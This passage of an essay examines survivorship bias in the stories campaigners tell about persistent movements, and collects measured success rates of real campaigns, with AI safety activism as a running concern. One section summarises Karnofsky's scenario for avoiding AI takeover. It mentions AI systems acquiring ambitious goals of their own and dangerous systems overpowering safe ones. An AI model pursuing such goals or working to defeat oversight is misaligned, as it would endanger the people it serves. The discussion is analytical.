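The calculation also assumes that movements win or lose independently, which they often don't. Several communist governments fell within a few months in 1989, and each collapse made the next more likely. A speaker who cites Poland, Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia as four victories therefore has something closer to one independent example.

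Citing failures instead of successes doesn't solve the problem. Out of 2,000 movements, about 1,980 would have lost if the win rate were 1%, and about 1,600 if it were 20%. A pessimist could easily find five failures in either case, so they are as poor a guide to the win rate as five successes.

The fact that speakers keep returning to abolition and 1989 is at most weak evidence that victories are rare. Speakers prefer examples that the audience already knows, so they would probably repeat the famous ones even with 400 victories to choose from.

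### Why risky persistence looks wise afterwards

Stories of victory can also mislead people about the value of persistence. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organizations learn, began to think about this at a seminar on entrepreneurs who had started several companies. Marina Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the speaker praised them for not giving up after early failures and for winning support when most people were sceptical. It struck Denrell that these traits "were also necessary in order to fail spectacularly". A persistent and persuasive founder with a bad idea can lose a great deal of other people's money, far more than one who gives up quickly.

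Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, used a model to show that a risky practice unrelated to performance among all organizations can seem to improve performance among those that survive. Suppose that a practice makes both very good and very bad results more common but leaves the average unchanged. The companies with very bad results go out of business, so the remaining companies that took the risk mostly have good results, while nearly all the cautious companies survive with middling results. Anyone who compares only the surviving companies will conclude that the practice improves performance.

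The same thing could happen with political movements. The numbers in the following table are invented. A thousand movements hold out for everything they want, and a thousand others settle early for whatever they can get. A large win is worth 100 points, a small gain 20 and a collapse nothing. People forget the movements that collapse.

| | Movements that hold out | Movements that settle early |
|---|---|---|
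| Large wins | 50 | 10 |
| Small gains | 150 | 350 |
| Collapses | 800 | 640 |
| Average score, all movements | 8 | 8 |
| Average score, remembered movements | 40 | 22 |

On average, the two strategies do equally well. But someone who knows only the movements that people remember will think that holding out works almost twice as well as settling. They will also greatly overestimate the odds of a large win. Of the 200 remembered movements that held out, 50 had a large win, or one in four, compared with one in twenty of all the movements that held out.

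Collapses may also do harm, because they waste supporters' money and discredit an idea. If each collapse lowered the score by five points, the average would be 4 for movements that hold out and 4.8 for those that settle, so settling would be the better strategy. The remembered movements' scores would not change, so anyone studying only those movements would miss the difference.

However, if only a large win counts, the table gives no reason to settle, because holding out raises the chance of a large win from 1% to 5%. Some people in AI safety see their situation this way because they think half-measures would not prevent extinction. Denrell's argument implies that their chance is lower than the famous cases suggest, but they might still be right to hold out.

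The movements that survived the most don't necessarily have the most to teach. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens describe a simple model in which the survivors' average skill can rise at first and then fall as selection continues.

Even when we know about failures, we tend to describe them differently from successes. Denrell told Krakovsky that people call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly. Likewise, people who refuse to compromise may be remembered as steadfast if they win and as fanatics if they lose. Someone who then searched history for steadfast movements would find a disproportionate number of winners.

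Denrell also asked some experts in business "best practices" whether they had studied failures as well as successes. They said they hadn't, because they were "interested in success". Knowing about the problem may not be enough to avoid it. In an experiment by Lifchits and colleagues, selected success stories swayed even people who recognized the bias.

### Whether winners' reasons can improve the estimate

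A commenter under Özden's post objected that he was "a bit too humble", arguing that movements win or lose for reasons that people can study. Civil disobedience worked against segregation because enforcing the law meant using ugly violence to stop people from doing peaceful things, such as sitting in certain seats. Protesters showed how unjust the law was by breaking it on camera and accepting the punishment. Climate activists who throw soup at a van Gogh painting reveal no such injustice, so the commenter thought their protests would backfire.

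This is a serious reply to the sceptics. Someone who understands why a movement won can ask whether their own cause has the same advantages and adjust their estimate of its chances, rather than treat the victory as just one success among 2,000 attempts. Even a collection of winners may help show what victory requires. But to tell whether an advantage improves the odds, we also need to know how many losing movements had it, so the commenter was right to include the losers.

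People can also easily invent a convincing explanation after the fact. Özden replied that his group's unfinished research had found no large harm to public opinion from protests with an obscure connection to their goal. Another commenter, who had recently reviewed the scientific literature on protests, thought the limited evidence pointed, if anything, to a positive effect from protests like the soup-throwing. The first commenter admitted to relying on common sense. An explanation that seemed obvious from one famous victory therefore found little support when applied to a new case, though this doesn't prove that soup-throwing works, and a protest can affect a campaign in ways that opinion polls don't capture.

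Özden suggests that researchers should decide which movements are relevant before looking at how they turned out, and then study all of them. Most campaigners can't wait for that. A commenter who runs PauseAI US wrote that there is no great literature for her to follow, and that she expects local conditions and the particular politics of AI to matter more than which approach worked best for other movements. Her view gives her a reason to campaign without historical evidence that she will succeed, but it also means she can't learn much about her chances from other movements' victories.

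Özden himself attributes a good deal to luck and timing. The founders of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, ran very similar campaigns a year before they launched it, without much success. Then the group grew very rapidly around the world. Özden thinks the founders had a good plan and, after enough attempts, started something at the right time, so he doesn't consider the growth a fluke. He may well be right, but he is drawing a lesson about persistence from a group that people have heard of because it grew.

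## The view that the examples were never about odds

Someone could accept everything the sceptics say about odds and still tell the story of Charter 77. Its signatories asked a police state to keep its own promises and knew they would probably suffer for it. People who admire them for that would have the same reason to if the communist government were still in power. On this view, the story is about how to behave when one expects to lose, so its lesson doesn't depend on how often such causes succeed.

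Václav Havel gave the best-known statement of the idea in a book-length interview with the journalist Karel Hvížďala, conducted by underground mail between Prague and West Germany in 1985 and 1986 and published in English as *Disturbing the Peace*. Hope, he said, is a state of mind and "is not prognostication" (Havel Center, *Disturbing the Peace* page). The longer extract in Brain Pickings' *The Great Czech Playwright Turned Dissident Turned President Václav Havel on Hope* (2019) adds that hope does not essentially depend on any "estimate of the situation". Havel described hope as "the certainty that something makes sense, regardless of how it turns out", and distinguished it from optimism, the conviction that something will turn out well.

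Havel claimed less in this passage than people suggest when they quote it to end arguments about odds. In the Havel Center's version, a hopeful person can work for a cause because it is good, and "not just because it stands a chance to succeed". The word "just" leaves the chance of success among the reasons. In the same interview, Havel also made a claim about odds: nobody knows a society's hidden potential, so its apparent obedience is misleading. Kuran built his model on much the same idea a few years later. Havel therefore held two independent opinions, that hope does not need a good forecast and that the bad forecasts were unreliable.

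He thought the deepest roots of hope were in something transcendental but, unlike a Christian, he could not describe it. He told Hvížďala that we either have hope or we don't, which is little help to a reader who has none.

An earlier open letter, Havel's *Milý pane Ludvíku…* ("Dear Mr Ludvík…"), is more practical. It answers the novelist Ludvík Vaculík, who had suggested that people should either avoid anything that leads to prison or consider whether the risk is worth it to them. Havel replied that this is good advice for someone about to rob a supermarket, who has to weigh the risk against the expected loot. But the Czechoslovak authorities also jailed people for novels. They had jailed Jiří Gruša for *The Questionnaire* and left Vaculík alone over *The Guinea Pigs*, and they could as easily have done the reverse. Havel's first argument is that nobody can calculate a risk that depends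 on the whims of the police. This is true only up to a point, because a dissident plainly runs a bigger risk than a bystander. His second is that writing a novel is a decent activity, not a gamble for loot, so the risk of prison that the state has added to it is no argument against it.

### What defeat does to the people who lose

In *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908), the American philosopher Josiah Royce defined loyalty as a person's willing, practical and thoroughgoing devotion to a cause. He thought people need loyalty because it gives them a plan for their lives. He argued that defeat can strengthen it, because followers grieve for what they have lost and imagine it as better than anything the visible world ever contained. His main example was ancient Israel, whose prophets turned their lost kingdom into an ideal that outlasted the empires that had conquered it.

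But grief and imagination can strengthen loyalty to bad causes just as well as to good ones. The Palestinian American critic Edward Said, in *Reflections on Exile and Other Essays* (2000), recalls arriving in the United States in the 1950s and meeting white southerners who spoke romantically of the Confederacy. One of them told him at Princeton, "We were defeated by the business ethic." They said little about the people whose enslavement the Confederacy had existed to preserve. Royce said we should be loyal to loyalty itself, and so choose causes that help other people live by their own loyalties and reject causes that depend on destroying them. The Confederacy fails this test because slaveholders sold husbands away from wives. But we are then using the test, rather than the defeat, to decide which lost causes deserve any loyalty.

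Said's essay "On Lost Causes", from the same book, is about who gets to declare a cause lost. He wrote it about two years after the 1993 Oslo agreement between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which he regarded as a surrender. He argues that a cause is lost when somebody judges it to be, so we should ask who is judging and when. Opponents want the cause judged lost, and they pile up accomplished facts to convince the other side that it cannot win. Said concludes that the final decision belongs to the people whose cause it is.

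He also describes how Palestinian activists chose their historical examples. After 1968 they modelled themselves on the Vietnamese and thought they had a lot in common with Cubans, Angolans and South Africans. Comparing themselves with the Armenians, the American Indians or the Australian Aborigines hardly seemed possible. In the years before Oslo they kept the hopeful examples but used them as a reason to settle instead of fight. They reasoned that the others had succeeded because their circumstances were more favourable, so Palestinians would have to be more accommodating.

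Said grants that a people defeated as badly as the Palestinians seldom returns in triumph, yet he closes by wondering whether any lost cause can ever really be lost. In his view, only a cause's supporters may declare it lost. That can't be right as a forecast, because one stubborn supporter would then stop a cause from ever being lost. It makes more sense as a rule about who decides whether to give up. An indifferent outsider may well predict the result better than a believer. An AI executive who says that governments will never agree to a pause might be correct, but that doesn't entitle him to decide whether other people should campaign for one.

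The replies that Havel, Royce and Said would give despairing campaigners do not improve the odds of success. Havel would say that their work can make sense even if it fails, Royce that losing may bind them more closely to the cause, and Said that they should not let their opponents tell them it is over.

### Death with dignity

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a version of this position to AI in a post on the forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022, announcing that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He put humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI at roughly zero. Since people find it hard to stay motivated by a goal they don't expect to reach, he proposed that they work instead for humanity to die having made a more respectable effort to survive. He called the post an April Fool's joke at the end, then partly retracted this by describing it as a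 preview of what he might need to say later.

Dignity sounds like a word of Havel's, but Yudkowsky defined it by the odds. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, then the odds of survival are *p* divided by 1 − *p*, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that:

$$L=\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Yudkowsky measured dignity in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns one bit. Going from a one-in-a-million chance to even odds would take about twenty doublings. A beautiful gesture that doesn't make survival more likely earns no dignity. Yudkowsky pointed out that humanity would survive if enough people earned enough bits, though he told his readers not to get their hopes up.

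He also used the idea to warn people against desperate and unethical schemes, which he expected to fail and leave everyone worse off. He also warned against assuming some convenient luck and planning only for the world in which it happens, because someone who does this a few times is no longer planning for the real world.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replied with *Success Without Dignity* (2023). He thought humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety grew no further and had no surprising insights. His scenario starts with AI systems of roughly human ability, and it might be fairly easy to make them do what their supervisors intend. Developers could catch some of the remaining problems with basic precautions, such as training other AIs to argue that a system is dangerous. Safe systems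 might then greatly outnumber dangerous ones, and could do safety research or help produce a demonstration of danger strong enough to make governments act.

Karnofsky considered three ways this could go wrong. AI might race past human ability too quickly, it might develop ambitious goals of its own before it reached that level, or a few dangerous systems might be able to defeat many safe ones. He judged each plausible but less than 50% likely. But if each had a 40% chance and they were independent, the chance of avoiding all three would be only about 22%, which is still consistent with his 10% figure.

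He added that successful human ventures usually look terrible from close up, citing the eradication of smallpox. That is a fair answer to someone who concludes from the muddle around AI that humanity is doomed, though failed ventures also look terrible from close up.

Neither man has changed his mind much in public. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs, and he repeated the demand in his 2025 book with Nate Soares. The book's title is as grim as the 2022 post, but in the last chapter, "Where There's Life, There's Hope", they recall that many people after the Second World War expected a nuclear war that never came. So he too now draws on a disaster that people managed to avoid. Karnofsky joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. On the *80,000 Hours* podcast that October, he talked about useful AI safety work that too few people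 were doing.

### Where the odds come back in

There is a good argument that a low chance of survival is no reason to quit. Suppose one person can raise humanity's chance from 2% to 2.1%, and another, in a luckier world, can raise it from 60% to 60.1%. With eight billion people alive, each saves eight million lives on average, so the first has as much reason to keep working as the second.

(Yudkowsky's measure gives a different answer here. Going from 2% to 2.1% takes about twelve times as many bits as going from 60% to 60.1%. Bits of dignity rank the projects available in one world correctly, but they are misleading when someone compares a nearly hopeless cause with a promising one.)

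The argument assumes that both people can add a tenth of a percentage point. Whether they can probably depends on where they start. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both picture the chance of survival as an S-shaped curve, on which effort moves the log-odds. If many things have to go right, fixing one of them does little good while most of the others are still broken, and near the top there is not much left to fix. For a small push, the gain in probability is proportional to

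$$p(1-p)$$

which is 0.25 when the chance is 50%, and 0.0196 when it is 2%. The same small effort therefore buys about 13 times as much probability at 50% as at 2%. The gap is smaller for big pushes, as the next table shows for a project that doubles the odds.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 2% | 3.9% | 1.9 |
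| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Nobody has measured whether effort on AI safety moves the log-odds in this way, and some kinds of work surely don't. But if it is even roughly true, the baseline matters to someone who starts at 2%, because the same effort would do much more good in a cause with equal stakes and even odds. The usual reply is that extinction is worse than almost anything else a person could work to prevent, so the stakes aren't equal. That may well make up for a factor of 13, but it less obviously makes up for a factor of 250, which the formula gives for a baseline of one in a thousand.

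The baseline also affects which AI safety work to do. Suppose a reckless plan has a one-in-ten chance of reversing the outcome, whether that would have been survival or failure. If the chance of survival is 2% without the plan, the plan raises it by 9.6 percentage points, but if it is 60%, the plan lowers it by 2. Someone who wrongly believes that failure is almost certain may therefore choose gambles that make survival less likely.

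Karnofsky worried about something similar. He described a common attitude that only a miracle can save us, so all that matters is buying time for one and supporting brilliant people who might produce it. Anyone who thinks the outcome is still open will also value duller things, like explaining the problem clearly and having a good reputation with regulators. He admitted some suspicion that the miracle attitude suits people who would rather do research than deal with public relations.

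### Kundera's charge and Havel's petition

The novelist Milan Kundera had raised a harsher suspicion of this kind against Havel in 1969. RFE/RL's *The Debate That Won't Die* translates long passages of their exchange. After Soviet tanks ended the reforms of the Prague Spring in August 1968, Kundera wrote that the reforms had survived in essentials and that there was great hope for the near future. Havel called this an illusion. Kundera then asked what purpose Havel's "risky acts" served if no hope remained. He thought they could only be meant to expose the world as hopelessly immoral and to display their author as pure, which he called "moral exhibitionism".

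Kundera allowed that an honest person under a dictatorship may need to shout out his disagreement once, even if it ruins him and helps nobody. His main complaint was that someone eager to display himself will prefer to see the situation as hopeless, because then nobody can expect him to think about tactics. Likewise, supporters of the reckless plan above need the baseline to be low, so they have a motive for believing that it is.

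In 1972 Havel circulated a petition asking the party leader, Gustáv Husák, to include political prisoners in the traditional Christmas amnesty. According to Reason's *Milan Kundera's Eternal Feud With Václav Havel*, thirty-four intellectuals signed it and Kundera did not. Husák released nobody. Kundera later gave the same choice to Tomas, the surgeon in his novel *The Unbearable Lightness of Being* (1984). Tomas refuses to sign because he decides that signing, though perhaps noble, would certainly be useless, and that it would frighten his wife and make the secret police visit more often.

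Havel answered in the same interview where he talked about hope, and Reason quotes his reply at length. He conceded that the critics might seem to have been right, since the prisoners stayed in prison. But he said that when they came out, they all told him the petition had given them great satisfaction and made their time in prison feel meaningful. He also believed that people's "civic backbones began to strengthen again" with the petition, and that Charter 77 grew out of it.

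Havel's reply is odd for someone who thinks an act can make sense however it turns out, because he defended the petition by what it had achieved. It failed in its stated aim but achieved a smaller one that was worth the signatures. The view that the examples are not about odds is much easier to believe in this form. An act may have terrible odds of bringing about the great victory and still have excellent odds of doing some definite good along the way.

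Havel gave this answer in 1986, before the revolution, which nobody had foreseen, so he wasn't relying on its success. Later commentators have been less careful. RFE/RL, for example, ends by crediting Czechoslovakia's freedom in large part to Havel's moral exhibitionism. If the regime had lasted another twenty years, the petition would have comforted the prisoners just as much, and Kundera would have been just as right or wrong about Havel's motives. We should still discount the claim about backbones somewhat, because Havel was judging his own petition and nobody can know how Charter 77 would have gone without it. The harm that Tomas worried about was also real. RFE/RL grants that protesters brought hardship on their families, including children who had no say in it.

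Havel's account of hope makes the problem of motives worse in one respect. He told Hvížďala that the more unpromising the situation in which someone shows hope, the deeper that hope is. A movement that admires people for such hope gives them a reason to exaggerate how unpromising their situation is. Yudkowsky's scoring rule partly guards against this because display earns no bits, but nobody can check how many bits a project has earned.

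### If outcomes don't matter, why are the heroes winners?

A speaker who cared only about conduct could choose examples from causes that lost as readily as from causes that won, and would have far more to choose from. Yet speakers keep citing abolition and the revolutions of 1989.

Havel suggested a reason in his 1969 reply to Kundera, where he complained that his countrymen adored brave acts once these were safely in the past and history had "ratified" them. They were reserved about acts in the present, which needed support much more, because they might be backing a mistake or end up in a minority. Speakers who want an audience to agree will choose acts that carry no such risk.

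People admire some figures who lost. Said quotes the novelist Marguerite Yourcenar, who thought that love of lost causes belongs to every country and every age, and who gave General Gordon at Khartoum and Napoleon at Waterloo as examples. She was writing about *The Nobility of Failure*, Ivan Morris's book on Japanese heroes who lost, from medieval times to the kamikaze pilots of the Second World War. These examples suggest that people will admire courage in the service of almost anything.

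The White Rose, a small group of students and one professor in Munich, is a better test because it failed and hardly anyone now doubts that it was right. Between June 1942 and February 1943, its members wrote six anonymous leaflets urging Germans to resist the Nazi government. A university caretaker caught Hans and Sophie Scholl with the sixth. Four days later a court condemned them and their friend Christoph Probst, and the state beheaded all three that afternoon. It executed three more members within the year. No revolt followed, and the government fell to foreign armies in 1945.

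Kundera's charge doesn't fit the White Rose, because people who want to show off don't hide their names. The group also cared about results. Sophie Scholl told the court that somebody had to make a start, and that many others believed what the group had written but did not dare to say it. In Kuran's terms, she was willing to protest alone and hoped that others would protest once they had company, but too few were willing to.

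A movement can fail completely and still teach people how to act, but later events affect which failed movements people remember. German schools bear the Scholls' name because a state that shares their opinion of the Nazis replaced the one that killed them. If Germany had won the war, its schools would have taught that the Scholls were traitors, or more likely would not have mentioned them. This is roughly what Thompson meant when he wrote that historians remember people whose hopes anticipated later developments.

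The list of examples leaves out people who were equally brave and stubborn for causes that later generations think mistaken. This omission doesn't distort anyone's estimate of the odds, because nobody cites the White Rose to show that leaflets bring down dictators, but it can still distort ideas about how to behave. If AI proves much less dangerous than the pessimists believe, they may be forgotten, or remembered as we remember the followers of the self-described prophet Joanna Southcott.

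The best reply is to judge people by what they had reason to believe. The second leaflet of the White Rose reported that Germans had murdered 300,000 Jews in Poland, and the people who wrote it did not need to know how the war would end to know what they ought to do. Someone who takes them as a model for work on AI safety can likewise act without knowing whether the work will succeed. But they still need evidence that the danger is real, and stories about brave people don't provide it.

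## How often persistent movements have failed

The 2,000 movements in the sceptics' example are imaginary, but a few social scientists have tried to count real ones. They chose groups, campaigns or political issues without regard to who won, then looked up the results. The share of winners ranges from more than half to less than a fifth, largely because the researchers included different kinds of attempt and defined winning differently.

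### Gamson's challenging groups

The best-known count is in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) by the American sociologist William Gamson. He doubted the common view that American politics was open to any group that organized, so he checked what had happened to groups that tried. According to the textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, he picked 53 organizations at random from the hundreds active in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He built his list from history books, so it left out any group that no historian had mentioned.

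Gamson asked whether each group's opponent came to accept it as a legitimate voice for the people it represented. He also asked whether those people gained new advantages, such as higher wages, during the challenge or its aftermath. As Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, explains, combining the two answers gives four possible outcomes. Gamson's groups divided like this:

| | Gained new advantages | Gained none |
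|---|---|---|
| Opponent accepted the group | Full response: 20 groups (38%) | Co-optation: 5 groups (9%) |
| Opponent did not accept the group | Pre-emption: 6 groups (11%) | Collapse: 22 groups (42%) |

In a pre-emption, the opponent grants some of a group's demands but still refuses to deal with the group. In a co-optation, the opponent recognizes the group but grants none of its other demands.

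Altogether 58% of the groups won acceptance, new advantages or both. If success means changing the world and not just being accepted, the five co-opted groups count as failures, because they won acceptance without new advantages. That lowers the rate to 49%, the figure Fuller gives for groups that achieved most or all of the advantages they sought.

Both figures are far above the 1% in the sceptics' example, and they come from a random sample. But as several critics complained, a large proportion of the sample is trade unions, and a union can win a pay rise without changing how the country works. Groups that wanted to remove their opponents succeeded less often than groups that wanted something from them. Giugni reports that when two other researchers reanalysed the data in 1979, this difference in goals mattered more than anything else they tested. In 1980, however, Jack Goldstone argued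 that national crises explained success better than the groups' own choices did. The causes that people call hopeless usually ask for a great deal, so Gamson's average probably overstates how often they succeed.

It can also be hard to say whether a group won. The Townsend Movement, which began in 1934, wanted the government to pay $200 a month to every American aged sixty or over, funded by a sales tax. Congress never adopted the plan, but the movement influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, which gave many old people a pension. By a strict standard the movement failed, though most pensioners would probably disagree.

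### Campaigns with at least a thousand people

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as a success only if it achieved its whole aim within a year of its peak and had a visible effect on the result. By this strict test, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

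Chenoweth later extended the count to 2019. Among campaigns that had ended by then, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded. Since 2010, success rates have fallen to below 34% for nonviolent campaigns and about 8% for violent ones, although people started more nonviolent campaigns in those years than in any earlier decade. Chenoweth partly blames smaller crowds and too much reliance on street demonstrations.

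Critics have objected that the data omit some campaigns and that many campaigns listed as nonviolent included people who threw stones or fought the police. These objections mostly affect the comparison between violent and nonviolent methods. A bigger problem for estimating how often hopeless causes win is that the data include only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants.

In Kuran's model, nine people end up protesting in country A and two in country B. A researcher who ignored protests of fewer than five people would record only the one in country A. Similarly, Chenoweth and Stephan's data include a dozen dissidents whose leaflets start a revolution, but not a dozen who print leaflets for ten years and go to prison. People are also more likely to join a campaign that seems to be winning, so requiring a minimum size partly selects for success.

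Success rates based only on large campaigns could greatly overstate a new group's chances. Suppose that 1,000 groups set out to bring down their governments and 100 of them each attract a thousand people. Of those 100, 50 succeed, and of the other 900, 5 succeed. The success rate is 50% for the large campaigns but 5.5% for all the groups. Nobody knows how many small groups there were, so nobody can correct the published figures. Those figures are useful to someone deciding whether to join a campaign that is already large, but not to the first dozen people deciding whether to start one.

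### Issues that never reached the news

Small and obscure attempts are hard to study because there is no list of them. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, found a way to include some. They sampled the reports that organizations must file when they lobby the US federal government, which gave the busiest organizations the best chance of selection. They then interviewed a lobbyist from each selected organization about whatever issue the lobbyist had worked on most recently.

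This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, and the researchers followed all of them for four years. Some were famous, such as permanent normal trade relations with China. Others were obscure, such as how much clinical social workers should be paid for treating patients in nursing facilities.

Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on six in ten after four. When it did change, the change was more often large than modest. The book calls lobbyists "a surprisingly ineffectual lot" if their job is to produce change. It attributes much of our mistaken impression of lobbying to journalists and scholars who study captivating but atypical examples.

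This study also comes closest to measuring persistence, because people had lobbied on 62 of the 98 issues for at least six years. American farmers, for example, had spent decades trying to sell more produce to Cuba. They had well-funded organizations, sympathetic members of Congress and a market ninety miles from Florida, but the bill their allies introduced in every Congress from 2001 never came close to passing.

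Policy can change in ways campaigners didn't want, so Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues (2008), in *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates*, counted the sides in each dispute. Of the 214 sides, 133 wanted to change existing policy. Fewer than one in five of these challengers got everything they wanted within two years, and about one in ten got part of it. After four years, 38% of the challengers had achieved at least something. Seven in ten of the sides defending existing policy got everything they wanted within two years. The challengers were more active than the defenders and had about as much money, staff and members, so a lack of resources doesn't explain the difference.

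In a review of the book, Yackee (2010) asked whether change on 40% of issues in four years shows a bias toward the status quo or shows that policy changes often. The answer depends on what one expected, and someone who thinks policy never changes should be pleasantly surprised by 40%. But even the most obscure of these issues had a professional lobbyist in Washington, and most hopeless causes don't have one.

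### Places where nobody protested

All these researchers began with people who had already organized. In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, McAdam complains that sociologists mostly study major movements one at a time, and so exaggerate how common movements are. He and Hilary Boudet wanted a list of places where people had good reason to protest, whether or not anybody did. Federal environmental law gave them one, because it requires a formal review of energy projects that may pose serious environmental risks. Between 2006 and 2011 they compared 20 communities where companies had proposed such projects.

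Only one of the 20 communities produced a movement, and it was tame and brief. Of the 28 protests, 24 took place there. Nobody damaged any property, and the police made no arrests. In almost a third of the communities, people came to see the project as a welcome source of jobs.

This study measures how often movements start, not how often they win. A community without protests might have stopped its project with letters or a lawsuit. Communities that welcomed a project had nothing to protest, and excluding them raises the share with a movement from 5% to about 7%. That is still very low for places where sociologists would have predicted protests.

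McAdam also describes a 1982 experiment in which Gamson and two colleagues put people in a plainly unjust situation. They paid 33 groups of volunteers to discuss the case of a petrol station owner whom an oil company wanted to evict. The person in charge pressed them harder and harder to take the company's side on camera, until it was obvious that the company was using them to win in court. Slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted.

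### From large campaigns to all attempts

The next table puts the main results together, starting with the most selective list.

| What the researchers counted | What they counted as a win | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent campaigns with at least 1,000 people, 1900–2006 (Chenoweth and Stephan) | The whole aim, within a year of the peak | 53% |
| Violent campaigns, same rules | The same | 26% |
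| Nonviolent campaigns since 2010 (Chenoweth) | The same | Under 34% |
| 53 American challenging groups, 1800–1945 (Gamson) | Acceptance and new advantages | 38% |
| The same groups | Acceptance, new advantages or both | 58% |
| 98 lobbying issues (Baumgartner and colleagues) | Any change in policy within four years | About 40% |
| 133 sides seeking change on those issues (Hojnacki and colleagues) | Everything they wanted, within two years | Under 20% |
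| The same sides | At least something, within four years | 38% |
| 20 communities facing a risky project (McAdam) | A movement appears at all | 5% |

Under the strictest definitions of a win, the success rate falls from 53% for large nonviolent campaigns to 38% for organized groups and under 20% for everyone who lobbies over a grievance. If one threatened community in twenty produces a movement, and half of those movements were to win, only one community in forty would win by protesting.

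These comparisons are rough because the lists differ in more than their selectiveness. Overthrowing a government is harder than changing a Medicaid payment, and two years is a short time. Gamson's most generous measure gives a higher success rate than Chenoweth and Stephan's strict one, even though his groups were often smaller. But filters at the start of a count consistently exclude attempts that had little chance, so we should expect a lower rate without those filters. People in AI safety can ignore the last row, because their cause already has organizations.

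None of these researchers recorded which attempts had looked hopeless to informed people at the time, so the success rate of persistent lost causes is still unknown. Unless informed people's judgements are worthless, it must be lower than the rate for ordinary causes, so a third or a half is better read as a ceiling than as an estimate.

### Causes that persisted and have not won

After the atomic bombings of 1945, many people concluded that only a world government could prevent a nuclear war. Americans founded the United World Federalists in 1947, and it soon had tens of thousands of members. In 1949 more than 100 members of the House of Representatives supported a resolution to make world federation an aim of American foreign policy. The movement shrank quickly after the Korean War began in 1950. Small groups still campaign, but no world federation exists. The nuclear war that the federalists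 thought only their plan could prevent has not happened so far.

The American writer Henry George proposed in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that governments should abolish every tax except one on the value of land. The book was a bestseller, and in 1886 George came second in the election for mayor of New York, ahead of Theodore Roosevelt. His followers have promoted the single tax ever since. Some places now tax land more heavily than buildings, but no country funds itself by a land tax alone.

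L. L. Zamenhof, an eye doctor in Warsaw, published Esperanto in 1887. He hoped everyone would learn it as a second language and that this would make nations less hostile. Esperanto speakers lobbied the League of Nations in the 1920s, but France opposed them, and Hitler and Stalin later persecuted them. They still hold congresses, write novels and occasionally raise children in the language, but people who need a common second language usually learn English.

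Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Why do social movements fail*, describes two more failed movements. He chose them because they resemble effective altruism and the rationality community, a network of people trying to reason better, closely connected with Yudkowsky.

The supporters of the Spanish Enlightenment, which Sempere dates from 1750 to 1850, founded learned societies and wrote plays against arranged marriage. About 37,000 people, a quarter of Madrid's population, saw the most popular play. In 1795 one of their societies produced an excellent and widely read report on agriculture, but nothing came of it. When Napoleon invaded, many of them took positions in the new administration, so ordinary Spaniards regarded them as traitors. After the French lost, the king sent most of them into exile.

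General Semantics was a movement to make people more rational, founded by Alfred Korzybski. Sempere dates it from 1938 to 2003, when its institute considered joining a university in Texas to survive. He suggests that it declined because Korzybski died, his followers split into two organizations that competed for money, and the courses may not have worked. S. I. Hayakawa, a leading member, predicted that one of the two organizations would survive as long as the subject did, because it did not depend on any one man. He then became that organization's president and left to run a university.

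Sempere picked both movements because they failed, so his explanations for their failure have the same weakness as explanations drawn only from winners. Plenty of successful movements also lost their founders or split. It is also debatable whether the Spanish Enlightenment failed. Spain abolished the Inquisition for good in 1834, and several institutions from that time still exist, including the Royal Spanish Academy and the Prado.

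Five failures refute the claim that persistent people always win in the end, unless there is no limit on how long winning can take. They can't establish a failure rate.

### Failure or not yet

A supporter of Esperanto might answer that it hasn't failed but hasn't won yet. Statisticians call a case *censored* if it is still running when they stop observing it. A patient who is alive when a medical trial ends is censored, because the researchers know only that the patient lived at least that long.

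Suppose someone follows 100 movements for ten years, after which 10 have won, 60 have dissolved and 30 are still campaigning. The final win rate could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 30 ever wins, to 40%, if they all do. Leaving them out, as Chenoweth did with unfinished campaigns, gives 10 wins out of 70, or 14%, but that is correct only if the unfinished movements go on to win at the same rate as the finished ones. The movements that take longest are the most likely to be unfinished, so this problem is worst for persistent movements.

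A movement may also dissolve before its cause wins. The Chartists were British working people who campaigned for the six demands of the People's Charter of 1838. Parliament rejected their huge petitions of 1839, 1842 and 1848. The movement faded after 1848 and held its last national convention in 1858. The table shows what happened to its demands.

| Demand | Year it became law |
|---|---|
| No property qualification for members of Parliament | 1858 |
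| Secret ballot | 1872 |
| Constituencies of roughly equal size | 1885 |
| Pay for members of Parliament | 1911 |
| A vote for every adult man | 1918 |
| A new Parliament every year | Never |

A researcher assessing Chartism in 1850 would have recorded total failure, but by 1918 five of its six demands had been granted. Every man got the vote that year, 79 years after the first petition. The movement failed even though most of its programme later succeeded, and we would need other evidence to know how much the Chartists contributed to that success.

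PPI, a Washington think tank, suggested that the lobbying study might have found a success rate above 50% if it had run longer. Out of every 100 issues, about 70 had not changed after two years and about 60 had not changed after four. The chance that a remaining issue would change therefore fell from about three in ten in the first two years to about one in seven in the next two. The four-year results don't show whether that chance would then have held steady or kept falling. If one in seven of the remaining issues changed in every later two-year period, more than 80 of the original 100 would have changed after twenty years. If the chance kept halving, to one in fourteen and then one in twenty-eight, only about 48 would have.

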